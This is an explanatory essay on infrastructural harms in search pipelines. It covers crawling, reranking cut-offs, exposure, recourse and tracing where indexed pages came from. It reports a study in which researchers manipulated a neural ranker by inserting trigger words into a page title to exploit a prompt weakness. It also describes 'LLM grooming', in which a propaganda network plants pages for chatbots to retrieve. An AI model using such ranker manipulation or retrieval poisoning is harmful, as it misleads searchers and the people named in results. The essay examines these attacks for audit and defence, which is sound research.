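# Infrastructural harms in search: unknown sources, missing recourse and dominant ranking providers

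## How a search pipeline works and who controls each step

A web search engine is software that returns links and other information in answer to a query. It does this through a series of steps called the search pipeline. The engine collects documents from the web, which form its corpus, and stores them in an index that a computer can search quickly. It then selects some that fit the query, ranks them and shows them. Few companies do all of this at scale. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that by 2020 Google handled nearly 90% of searches in the United States and Microsoft's Bing about 6%.

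An infrastructural harm in search arises from how companies build and control the pipeline, so it goes beyond a single bad result. To show such a harm, one has to know which step produced the outcome and who made the decision. This section follows one query, "bicycle repair shops", and one small workshop whose owner wants its website to appear in the results.

### Before anyone types the query

A search engine collects and stores pages before anyone searches. The web has no central register of pages, so Google finds them with a program called a crawler. According to Google's guide for site owners, the crawler revisits pages it knows, follows their links to new ones, and reads lists of pages that owners submit. Google learns of the workshop's new site if a page it already knows links to the site or if the owner submits a list. Google's software then determines which sites to visit, how often,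 and how many pages to take from each.

The site's owner also has some control over what crawlers can reach. The owner can list pages for crawlers to skip in a file called robots.txt, or block crawlers entirely by requiring a login. A crawler can also mia page without anyone choosing to exclude it, because the site's server is down when the crawler visits.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, identifies cost as a key reason why Google's index is so much larger than Microsoft's. The list of addresses is cheap, and most of the money goes on working out which pages are worth fetching and then fetching them. Not every corpus comes from a crawl. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes operators that take in a ready-made archive or a feed, or that contract for content.

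In the next step, indexing, Google's software analyses the text, images and video on a page and groups pages with similar content. From each group it picks one "canonical" page as the version that searchers will normally see. If a business directory carries the same text as the workshop's page, this grouping may determine which of the two searchers are likely to see. Google does not promise to index every page it processes. Poor content, awkward site design or a publisher's own tag asking search engines not to index the page can keep it out.

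The journal editorial *Re-orienting search engine research in information science* describes the quality threshold for entry into today's indexes as very low, which leaves most of the sorting to the ranking.

### From the whole index to a short list

When somebody types the query, the engine has to narrow billions of pages to a few hundred in a fraction of a second. The older method is lexical, meaning that it matches words. A standard formula, BM25, favours documents that share rare words with the query. It is fast because it uses an inverted index, which lists the texts that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. As *Retrieving Examples from Memory for Retrieval Augmented Neural Machine Translation* (2024) explains, the system then scores only the texts that contain at least one of the query's words. If the workshop's page says only "we fix bikes" and the query contains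 none of those words, plain BM25 never scores it.

Neural ranking is meant to match queries and documents by meaning. One kind of model converts the query and every document into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, so a page that says "we fix bikes" can match the query "bicycle repair". Another kind takes the query and one document together and scores the pair.

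The difference can be large. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with MonoT5, a neural model of the second kind, by running the query "famous doctor" on a snapshot of Wikipedia. BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1 on NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top. This was a single query, chosen because it needs more than keyword matching, and only the first author judged relevance, so the result illustrates the gap but doesn't show how large it usually is.

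Processing every document together with the query would take far too long, so search engines do it only for a short list. A fast first stage fetches candidates, and a slower, better model called a reranker reorders them. *Dynamic Trade-Off Prediction in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (2016) describes this as the dominant design for web search and cites a four-stage version at Bing. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that the candidate set usually holds between 50 and 1,000 documents.

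Timings in *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) show why search systems don't rerank every document. On one high-end graphics processor, the first stage answered a query in 48 milliseconds. A thorough reranker added 8.2 seconds because it called a language model 65 times to sort just 100 documents.

The ranking provider, meaning the company whose system orders the results, makes nearly all the choices at this step, including which models to use, how many candidates to keep and which signals to count. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, and that it doesn't accept payment for a higher rank. The searcher chooses the words of the query. Publishers, meaning anyone who makes content available on the web, can change their own pages but can't guarantee a higher rank.

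### Place 101

Suppose the reranker scores only the top 100 results from the first stage, and the workshop's page came 101st. The reranker might have put the page first, but it never scores it. If the engine shows only reranked results, the page does not appear. If the engine lists the remaining results below them, the page stays at 101, where most searchers won't see it.

*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (2026) proves this for recommendation systems. If a reranker only reorders the items it receives, the quality of the final list cannot exceed the share of relevant items that reached the reranker. On an Amazon film dataset, the first stage got only 2.95% of the relevant items into its top 100, so the average NDCG over the first ten results could not exceed 0.0295, even with a perfect reranker.

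How many relevant documents are lost in practice depends on the query. Abdalla and colleagues used deliberately hard queries, where a document's wording barely shows what makes it relevant. In one task, finding maths problems that can be solved with the same reasoning technique, their first stage placed 41% of the relevant documents in its top 100 and 87% in its top 1,000. A reranker limited to the top 100 would therefore miss more than half of the relevant documents in the top 1,000. In another task, finding a passage from a US Congress hearing from a vague recollection, the figures were 31% and 51%. Someone looking for a repair shop should get much better results.

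A wider window is the obvious fix, but it takes more time and may not work by itself. When Abdalla and colleagues simply gave the reranker a larger pool, the extra relevant documents did not lead to better rankings. A good candidate set is necessary but not sufficient, because later steps can also make the ranking worse. In a task about matching an author's writing style, a general-purpose reranker cut NDCG from 0.211 to 0.080 because it sorted by topic instead of style.

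### The results page and the written answer

After ranking the results, the search company decides how to lay them out. Google says it will probably show local results and no images for "bicycle repair shops", while "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up images. A voice assistant may read out a single result. A repair shop's page can hold the same rank under two layouts but be much easier to spot in one of them.

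In some systems, a language model then receives text from a few of the retrieved documents and writes an answer. The operator decides how many documents the model gets, which passages it gets from them, and whether the answer links to the documents. If the answer uses the workshop's page without linking to it, the searcher gets the information without visiting the page.

AI assistants can also search by writing a query, reading the results and trying again in other words, which helps when the first wording was poor. They still depend on what the first stage returns. In the congressional task, a search agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the right passage into its first ten results for about 19% of queries. When the test included the right passage among the candidates for the same model to judge, the figure was 96%. The model could usually recognise the right passage, but its searches seldom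 found it. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may write better queries but can still read only what an index returns.

### Exposure

Two pages on the same results list can get very different amounts of attention. Exposure is the share of users' attention that a document gets because of its position. Search companies can measure it, as *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) notes, by tracking people's eyes or by running experiments that swap results between positions. Researchers without such data often use a formula, which appears in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) among many other places:

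exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

This gives 1.0 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3, 0.39 at rank 5 and 0.28 at rank 11. The curve is steep at the top and nearly flat further down, so a page that slips from first to third loses 0.5 of exposure, while one that slips from 11th to 100th loses only 0.13.

This is a rough model of attention. It ignores page breaks, so 0.28 for 11th place seems too high for an engine that shows ten results at a time. Attention falls faster in other models, including one described by Ekstrand and colleagues in which it shrinks by a constant proportion at each step. If 80% of the people who look at one result go on to the next, 11th place gets about 0.11 of the attention that first place gets. Because the models differ this much, anyone who quotes an exposure figure should say which one produced it.

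Small differences in relevance can become large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. An engine that sorts by relevance puts the men in places 1 to 3. The formula then gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, for an average difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper describes the women's exposure as 30% lower. That fits the gap in points; as a proportion, it is about 45%.)

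Exposure also adds up across documents, so a group's total depends on how many of its documents enter the candidate set. Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024), in *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings*, give the example of a group with documents at ranks 1 and 5, for a total exposure of 1.39. Moving the second document up to rank 2 would add 0.24, while adding a third document at rank 11 would add 0.28. They conclude that retrieving more of a group's documents in the first stage usually increases its exposure more than moving the documents already retrieved to higher ranks.

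### The people and companies involved

The workshop is a publisher and the person with the broken bicycle is a searcher. Other people have a stake without taking part. Ekstrand and colleagues use "subjects" for the people the retrieved documents are about, such as a mechanic named in an angry review. Some subjects would rather nobody found the page, and they may have no control over the site that hosts it.

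A website that compares repair shops is a rival service to the search engine. It competes with the engine's own block of local results but relies on the engine to send it visitors.

Some companies buy search results from the owner of an index and display them under their own brand, an arrangement called syndication. Microsoft began in 1998 with a search engine licensed from another firm and did not create its own until 2005. A company that buys results controls its name and page design, while the supplier controls crawling, indexing and usually most of the ranking. Searchers may not know who the supplier is.

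AI assistants sit between the searcher and an index in much the same way. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) that tens of millions of people use chatbots to gather information they once looked for through a search engine. The assistant, rather than the person, then reads the publisher's pages.

### Why a page is missing

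Suppose the workshop's owner runs the search and the site doesn't appear. The search company may never have collected it, because no known page linked to it, robots.txt disallowed crawling, or the crawler fetched other pages instead. In that case, no system has assessed the page. Whole regions of the web can be underrepresented in this way. Ekstrand and colleagues recall work from the 2000s that found search engines under-indexed Chinese pages.

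The search company may instead have had the page and removed it. Its software may have treated the page as a duplicate or dropped it for low quality. The publisher may have left a "do not index" tag in place by mistake. Staff may have imposed a manual action, which is a penalty on a particular site, although some manual actions only lower a site's ranking.

The page may also be in the index but ranked low, either because it was at place 101 and the reranker never read it, or because the reranker read it and put it on the fourth screen.

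These cases look identical on the results page. Search Console, a Google tool for site owners, can show the owner whether a page is in the index, but an indexed page can still be missing from results because a tag blocks its display. Searchers, and people whom a page names, cannot look up someone else's site there, but they can search for the page's exact title. If the page appears, the engine has indexed it and ranked it low for the other query. If it does not, any of the three explanations is still possible.

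## Deciding whether a harm is infrastructural

When the bicycle workshop's page goes missing, the cause may be a one-off mistake that a correction would fix, or a feature of the search pipeline that will keep causing the same trouble until somebody changes it. Rezk and colleagues put the lasting problems in a category of their own, which they called "infrastructural".

### The Glasgow sessions

The study used participatory auditing, in which people affected by a system judge it by standards they set themselves. The researchers advertised on the University of Glasgow's campus, chose 21 of 32 applicants and held three sessions in November and December 2025, with four, nine and eight participants. Each session lasted two and a half hours. Participants first wrote down what mattered to them in ranked results, then did four tasks on a search interface the researchers had built for a snapshot of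 English Wikipedia.

In the first two tasks, all participants searched for "famous doctor", first with BM25 and then with MonoT5, which reordered BM25's top 100 results. MonoT5 beat BM25 on mean average precision as well as on NDCG, by 0.88 to 0.23. Mean average precision also runs from 0 to 1, and rises when relevant documents come early in the list. Participants found the second list far more credible. Some of them noticed that it mostly featured European men, which neither score measures, but they still thought the ranker was working as intended.

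In the third task, participants could switch between the two rankers, look up an article's country and page views, filter by those details, and turn on an "auto-fairness" function that evened out representation. The extra information helped them spot bias but did much less to help them fix it, because the filters could only act on what the earlier steps had supplied. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

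On this basis, Rezk and colleagues warn that transparency without recourse risks creating an illusion of accountability, in which people can diagnose a problem but do nothing about it. Recourse here means a way to contest a decision, get a reasoned answer and have an error corrected. The warning is plausible, but it rests on remarks about one prototype, and the researchers did not build a version with a working complaints route to compare it with.

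For the fourth task, the researchers tampered with the results for the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Both rankers normally handle this query well, with an NDCG of 0.80 for BM25 and 0.93 for MonoT5, and a mean average precision of 0.63 and 0.67. A biography of Helen Keaney normally ranked 17th. The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet, which exploited a known weakness in the prompt that MonoT5 uses to judge relevance. The biography rose into the top five, the only results shown on the screen.

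Participants accepted the list, although their instructions told them to read all five snippets carefully. Facilitators had to prompt them several times before anyone questioned the biography, and even then participants disagreed about who or what was at fault. They suggested in one note that the system had "hallucinated" the result, and in another that Keaney, who had done nothing, had staged a publicity stunt.

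Rezk and colleagues attribute the lapse to the trust that MonoT5 had earned in the earlier tasks. They may be right, but every group did the tasks in the same order, and none saw the tampered list first. Haste or inattention could also have caused the lapse.

### What the researchers counted

The lead author coded the transcripts and notes by theme and counted how often each theme came up. Relevance came up 22 times, the wish for more user control 20, corpus provenance 18, mechanisms for recourse nine and the concentration of power seven. Corpus provenance is the record of where each document came from, when and on what terms somebody took it, and what happened to it afterwards.

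These figures count mentions, not people, which is why relevance can score 22 among 21 participants. The facilitators also prompted some of the answers by handing out a diagram of the pipeline with a box for the corpus and asking where people wanted more information. After revealing the tampering, they asked what recourse people would want. So the counts show that searchers recognise these problems when somebody raises them, but they are much weaker evidence of how often searchers would think of them unaided.

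From the coded material the researchers built a taxonomy with four categories.

| Category | Concerns that participants raised |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | Misinformation, confirmation bias, misplaced trust in faulty rankings, the work of judging credibility |
| Representational | Missing minority perspectives, results that are all alike |
| Infrastructural | Documents of unclear origin, no recourse, openness to manipulation, power in the hands of a few ranking providers |
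| Downstream social | Political polarisation, stronger stereotypes, exclusion, unfair advantage for content tuned to AI rankers |

The epistemic row describes an injury to a person, such as believing something false, whereas "no recourse" in the infrastructural row describes the system and would be just as true on a day when nothing went wrong. Much of the argument over the infrastructural category is about this difference.

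### Earlier accounts of the problem

The concern is older than neural ranking. Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued in *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, that search engines systematically exclude some kinds of site and favour others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They doubted that the market would correct this.

At the time, some engines relied on human editors and others on crawlers whose exact workings were trade secrets. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, editors lowered their standards for a category when they felt it had too few entries. A site's inclusion could therefore depend on something its owner could not know.

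Introna and Nissenbaum wanted public oversight of search engines and disclosure of how they index and rank. Ten years later, Granka (2010) observed in *The Politics of Search* that neither had happened. Granka, who was then at Stanford and also worked in user research at Google, defended the secrecy, arguing that full disclosure would help spammers more than searchers and that if every engine copied one formula, a site that ranked badly in one would rank badly in all.

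The Tylenol task supports Granka's point about spam. The researchers could move the biography because others had already published MonoT5's weakness. But a publisher who wants an error corrected only needs to know what went wrong with one page, and a company can explain that without revealing how it weighs every signal.

Another objection is that search engines don't shape what people know. *Does Google shape what we know?* sets out the view that engines only direct attention towards content others provide, and that users' own choices determine the outcome. On this view, *Shaping the web* overstates engines' influence. Haider and Sundin, in *Invisible Search and Online Search Engines* (2019), give grounds for doubting that directing attention can be so clearly separated from shaping content. People who make information adapt it to suit the dominant engine, and material that ignores the engine's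 rules becomes harder to find. The engine therefore influences what people write as well as what they read.

Haider and Sundin also explain why the word "infrastructure" fits. People use the same search box to find bus timetables, medical advice and old colleagues, and it works so easily that they stop noticing it. Search has spread across everyday life, while a handful of companies control it, Google above all.

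Researchers who study harm in search have mostly used two other categories, allocative and representational harm. *Search and Society* (Mitra, 2025) gives examples of both. Allocative harm concerns who gets opportunities, for example when an advertising system shows women lower-paid jobs, or when a ranking cuts traffic to a site that depends on advertising. Representational harm concerns how people are portrayed, for example when searches for names common among Black Americans bring up advertisements for arrest records, or when image searches for occupations leave women out.

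In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, Mitra (2025) objects to this framing because researchers who ask an engine's owner to give each political side equal exposure accept that the owner should have such influence over public debate in the first place. Mitra therefore lists concentrated ownership of information platforms as a harm in its own right, alongside allocative and representational harms.

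General lists of AI harms address infrastructural harms less directly. The closest of the interpersonal and societal harms in *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) is loss of agency, where the use of a model damages someone's autonomy.

One event can fall under several of these categories, because "allocative" and "representational" describe what somebody lost, while "infrastructural" describes why the loss lasts and who can end it.

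### Four questions

Rezk and colleagues offer no rule for sorting a particular complaint. Their list and the older theories suggest four questions that an investigator could ask:

1. Would the harm persist if the company fixed this one result?
2. Can anyone outside the company locate the fault?
3. Can the affected person contest it?
4. Can that person go elsewhere?

A sensible rule is to call a harm infrastructural if it would persist or recur after the fix and the answer to at least one of the other questions is no. Without the first condition, hidden workings alone would be enough. Search companies keep their ranking details confidential, so almost every bad result in a commercial engine would qualify and the category would be useless.

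"Fixing the result" here means that the company corrects the decision behind the complaint without changing the rest of the pipeline. The harm recurs if the same thing then happens again to the same person or to others in the same position.

An outsider can locate a fault without the ranking formula by establishing whether it arose in collection, indexing, retrieval, ranking, page layout or the publisher's own site. Even this can be hard, as it was for the Glasgow participants, who had the tampered result in front of them and blamed the wrong causes.

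A complaints form gives people recourse only if they can use it and get an answer. Neophytou and Mitra (2026), in *Open, to What End?*, borrow an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who judged resources by what they enable each person to do. A staircase, for example, helps only those who can climb it. A form that asks for proof of site ownership would help a bicycle workshop owner who has a website, but not a mechanic who is named on someone else's page.

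A searcher can switch engines in seconds, but a publisher, or a person whom the results misrepresent, gains little from a rival engine unless searchers move there too. Neophytou and Mitra make this point about engines that communities might build for themselves. Such engines can meet local needs, but if a dominant engine sexualises women of colour in its results, most of the public will still see those results.

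### A stereotyped image result

Rezk and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which image searches for "CEO" returned mostly white men. If the search company replaced one of the photographs with a picture of a woman, the harm would persist because the rest of the page and the results for other occupations would stay the same.

Outsiders can prove the pattern by counting faces, but they can't easily tell what causes it. The photographs on the web may already be skewed. Searchers' past clicks may also play a part, since engines use them to adjust rankings, as Granka describes. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, raise another possible cause, the human assessors whose scores companies use to tune their rankers. These assessors follow written guidelines, which run to 168 pages at Google, and a bias could enter through the guidelines or the way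 assessors read them.

No individual woman can appeal, because nobody made a decision about her. Switching engines changes the images of chief executives that she sees, but not the ones everyone else sees. The harm is both representational and infrastructural. If a museum's picture search had the same skew, but its archivist answered complaints and relabelled the whole collection, visitors would suffer only a representational harm, because the archivist could end it.

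Some people would deny that the "CEO" result is wrong. Coghlan and colleagues describe several roles that a search engine might play. As a "Customer Servant" it returns whatever fits the words of the query, and as a "Librarian" it tries to work out what the searcher wants. Somebody who expects only a Customer Servant may see nothing wrong with photographs that mirror the web. The four questions can't settle that dispute, but they become useful once somebody has made the case that there is a harm.

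### A demoted shop

Suppose the bicycle workshop's site falls from third place to fortieth and loses most of its exposure and some customers. This loss is allocative, and whether it is also infrastructural depends on what happened.

If an employee of the search company penalised a shop's site by mistake and lifted the penalty after a complaint, the harm came from an ordinary error, however expensive, and ended when the penalty was lifted. If a software update pushed down every small shop whose site has few incoming links, restoring one shop does not help the others, and the next update may push the restored shop down again.

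After the update, Search Console can show the owner that the page is indexed, but not why it ranks fortieth. If the company refuses to consider complaints about rankings that its software produces, the owner cannot contest the drop either. Other search engines can replace little of the lost traffic where one company dominates, as Google does in the United States. The harm is then infrastructural by every criterion.

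A third possibility, which people with a grievance tend to overlook, is that other shops have better pages. In that case the owner's loss is real, but the search company has done nothing wrong. A fall in rank looks the same in all three situations, so an investigator can't tell from the fall alone which one occurred.

### A false page with no traceable author

An anonymous page accuses a named mechanic of selling stolen bicycles. Readers who believe it suffer an epistemic harm, and the mechanic loses business. If the search company removes the page and no copies exist, the mechanic's trouble may be over, and this too was an ordinary bad result rather than an infrastructural harm.

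A harm becomes infrastructural when the claim causing it remains available after a page is taken down. Other sites may have copied the claim, or an AI assistant may repeat it in a written answer without linking to a source. Outsiders then cannot tell which version came first.

One of the Glasgow participants, who had worked in education, said teachers used to handle such pages by telling students to look at the web address. The participant recalled a page full of awful claims about Nelson Mandela whose address led to the Ku Klux Klan. That check worked because the address showed who was behind the page, but the anonymous page leaves the mechanic with nobody to ask for a correction. The search company may know when and where its crawler found the page, but the mechanic doesn't see that record. Switching search engines wouldn't help the mechanic either, because other people are searching for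 the name.

The author is still to blame for the lie. The search company has the narrower responsibility of recording where the claim came from and letting the person named in it use that record. This responsibility matters even more because some people deliberately plant false pages in live systems.

### Objections to the category

The most obvious objection is that the taxonomy records worries. Participants in the Glasgow sessions didn't have to show that a search engine had lost them a customer or damaged their reputation, and the researchers chose the queries and built the interface. The worry about concentrated power, which one participant put as "there are two or three companies only", came from discussion, since the university prototype they used had no market share. The study therefore can't show how common or serious infrastructural harms are, and it would be a mistake to cite its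 counts as evidence of either.

An investigator can still use the taxonomy to decide what to look for, but evidence of actual injury has to come from other work, and it is scarce. Very few studies of fairness in search use logs of what people searched for and clicked on, as Mitra notes, probably because academics can't get access to them. A company's refusal to share data doesn't prove that the data would show harm.

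The sample is another weakness. Seventeen of the 21 participants were under 35, and most were students or researchers at or near one university. They took part as searchers, so the study provides little evidence about publishers, who perhaps have the most to lose from a ranking they can't appeal. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say later studies should include content creators, marginalised communities and platform workers.

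Twenty-one people are enough to show that a concern exists, but not how widespread it is. Introna and Nissenbaum raised much the same concerns by examining how early search engines chose and ranked sites, and Haider and Sundin did so by examining the place of search in daily life. This agreement provides some support, but less than independent measurements would, because these researchers work in overlapping academic fields and read one another's work.

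The hardest objection is that missing recourse can make a harm worse or longer but isn't a harm itself. Suppose the bicycle workshop ranks fortieth because 39 other pages are better. An appeal would change nothing, so the owner has lost no customers for lack of one. The same objection applies to unclear provenance and to a dominant provider.

One reply draws on Sen's idea that what people are able to do matters, and not only what happens to them. On this view, a publisher who could never contest an error is worse off than one who could, even in a year without errors. The *Playbook*'s concept of loss of agency suggests the same conclusion. But Neophytou and Mitra use Sen's idea to judge how open a search system is, and applying it to complaints would need its own defence.

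The objection should succeed against claims for compensation, because a claimant must first show a loss. Missing recourse then helps to explain why the loss continued. A regulator, however, has to decide how a pipeline should work before the next error happens, because afterwards it is too late to build an appeals process for the person affected. Mitra would go further and count concentrated ownership as a harm even where no one can point to a loss. That is a judgement about who should hold power over information, and counting workshop notes could not settle it.

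## Tracing where indexed content came from

Suppose the anonymous page accusing the mechanic of selling stolen bicycles is now the first Google result for the mechanic's name. The local newspaper has investigated the accusation, found it false and published a correction, but few searchers see it. Before the mechanic can get this fixed, somebody has to find out who is behind the page, how it got into the index and which step of the search pipeline ranked it first.

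Anyone can do a good part of this work with free tools. Some of it needs the newspaper's help, because only a site's owner can see certain records. The rest depends on records that only the search company has.

### The page and its owner

Search results change from day to day and pages disappear, so the investigator should first save the query, the date, the place and device, a screenshot of the whole results page, and the full text and address of the page being traced.

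Every domain name has a registration record that anyone can look up. It gives the company that sold the name, the date of registration and sometimes the owner. Many owners use a privacy service to hide their names. The mechanic can then ask the seller or the hosting company to pass on a complaint, or pay to seek a court order that makes them identify their customer. The date can still help, because a "local news" site registered three weeks before the accusation deserves more suspicion than one that has covered the town for ten years.

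Searching for an unusual sentence from the page, in quotation marks, brings up copies elsewhere. The copy with the oldest date may be the original, though a publisher can put any date on a page. Some sites publish little except copied material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that republish Russian state media and influencers and produce no original content. Finding the owner of such a site doesn't identify the original author, and correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged.

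### Crawler logs and opt-outs

A web server logs each request with the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. The newspaper can check its log to see whether Google's crawler, Googlebot, has fetched the correction. Any program can call itself Googlebot, so the newspaper should compare the network address with the list Google publishes. A genuine visit shows that Google fetched the page, but not that it indexed it. The anonymous site's log would be more interesting, but only the site's owner can open it.

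When a search company receives text under a licence, there is no crawler visit to trace. Outsiders rarely see the contracts, so they can't tell what a feed contains or when a document arrived through it.

Anyone can read a site's robots.txt file by adding "/robots.txt" to its domain name. The file shows which crawlers the owner currently asks to stay away. Publishers have other ways to opt out, each of which stops something different. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains the ones that apply to Google. Some concern "grounding", which means giving a language model retrieved text to base its answer on. Others concern AI Overviews, the written answers above Google's results, and AI Mode, its conversational search.

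| Control | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule for Googlebot | Stops Google fetching pages | May not remove a page from search |
| "noindex" tag | Keeps a page out of search | Takes it out of ordinary results as well as AI answers |
| "nosnippet" tag | Keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews | Also removes the preview text in ordinary results |
| Google-Extended, a name used in robots.txt | Stops use of pages to train Gemini models and to ground answers in the Gemini app | Does not keep a page out of AI Overviews |
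| AI setting in Search Console, new in 2026 | Removes a site's links and text from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Google's Discover feed | Does not cover training; works on a whole site or section, not single pages |

An investigator should check these controls before blaming Google. If the newspaper has used the new setting, its correction can't appear in an AI Overview about the mechanic. The anonymous page can still appear because, according to Google's help page, content from other sites remains available.

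Publishers who opt out may also lose more than they expect. Google sometimes puts its Top Stories, a row of news links, inside an AI Overview. The tracking company NewzDash found this in 15.5% of the US results it tracked that had Top Stories, but gave no sample sizes. Its chief executive thinks that publishers who opt out will probably lose those places too, though Google hasn't confirmed this.

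### What the newspaper can see in Search Console

Search Console shows the newspaper whether Google has indexed the correction, when Googlebot last fetched it, and which version Google treats as canonical. That version may be a copy without the newspaper's name on it.

In June 2026 Google added a report to Search Console that shows how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, by page, country, device and date (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The report launched without data on clicks or queries, and it combines AI Overviews with AI Mode. The newspaper could therefore learn that the correction appeared in 400 AI answers last month, but not what people had asked or what the answers said about the mechanic.

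Google first gave the report to some sites. *Google's generative AI search control*, a guide from the consultancy Something Inc., dates the worldwide release to 31 August 2026.

### Common Crawl and web archives

Common Crawl is a non-profit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and publishes the result for anyone to use. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of individual pages. Investigators can look up an address in either one to see the dates on which a crawler captured it.

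Archived copies can show that someone edited the accusation after the mechanic complained, or that the same words appeared on a forum months before the anonymous page existed. But the earliest capture proves only that the page was online by then, and it may have been up for a year already. If a page has no captures, the crawlers may have missed it or its owner may have blocked them.

Neither collection is Google's index. A page in Common Crawl may be missing from Google, or the other way around. Until 2024, Google let anyone open its stored copy of a page, which showed what its crawler had captured and when. Google has withdrawn that feature, so only the site's owner can now check. Many developers train the models behind AI assistants on Common Crawl. If the accusation is there, a model may have learned it in training, but the capture doesn't prove that it did.

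### Following an AI answer's citations

If an AI assistant repeats the accusation, the investigator should open every link it gives and check whether the page makes the claim. A link may be dead, lead to a page that never mentions the mechanic, or lead to a copy of the accusation.

The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, documented all of these failures in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

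The tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Licensing deals didn't guarantee better results. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet its paid version cited republished copies for three of the ten Tribune excerpts.

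The audit also showed how hard it is to prove that a company ignored an opt-out. The paid version of Perplexity correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles its crawler was not supposed to reach. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled articles in National Geographic, which blocks Perplexity. Perplexity may have ignored the opt-outs, but it could also have learned about the articles from other sites. ChatGPT, for example, cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler. Only the company's retrieval records would show how a tool got the text.

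The Tow Center ran each query once, and few people use a search tool to identify excerpts. Companies have since replaced the tools it tested, so the error rates apply to the tools available in early 2025.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied more ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers (EBU, 2025). Problems with sources were more common, affecting 31% of answers according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They affected 72% of Gemini's answers and fewer than 25% of each other assistant's.

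Broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their work, so the grading calls for some caution. But that interest doesn't easily explain why Gemini did so much worse than its rivals. Such a wide gap suggests good sourcing depends heavily on how a company builds its assistant. Results also improved over time. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, and the comparable figure in the later study was 37%.

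Even if every link supports the claim it is attached to, readers cannot fully trace where an assistant's answer came from, because they see only the answer and its links. The assistant can read a page without citing it, or take a claim from its training and attach a link that happens to agree.

### Planted pages

Some publishers put false pages online in the hope that search engines and AI assistants will pick them up. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested how well this was working for the Pravda network. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard questioned ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately targeting the material chatbots retrieve, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". One of the network's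 sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which fits the idea that its owners weren't writing for people.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They pointed out that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that endorsed it. In their view, the main cause was "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a chatbot finds little reliable material to retrieve.

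Their own test used 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. On 22 April 2025 they asked four chatbots each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four used a Pravda link to back up the false claim.

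All 34 citations came from the narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from those modelled on Pravda stories. If the network could outrank good reporting, some should have appeared for the widely debunked claims too. Their absence is decent evidence for data voids, although it comes from one day and three widely covered claims. Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and can't rule out that the chatbots made up some claims.

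The two explanations overlap, because people can create data voids deliberately. If a propagandist invents a laboratory and writes the only pages about it, the void and the planted content appear together. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids are artificial, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the research group ISD, describes grooming as an attack on data voids. So the evidence suggests that planted pages seldom displace good sources but can supply the answer when there are none.

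The search company's choices matter as well. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, although every chatbot got the same questions. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues could see what the chatbots had retrieved, so neither could explain the difference.

A private person's name is usually a data void. Hardly anyone has written about the mechanic, so one anonymous page can dominate the results even if its author has no special skill. The newspaper's correction is the obvious way to fill the gap, provided the pipeline delivers it.

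### Finding the step that went wrong

The investigator now has the anonymous page at the top, a correction that few people see, and four places where the fault might lie.

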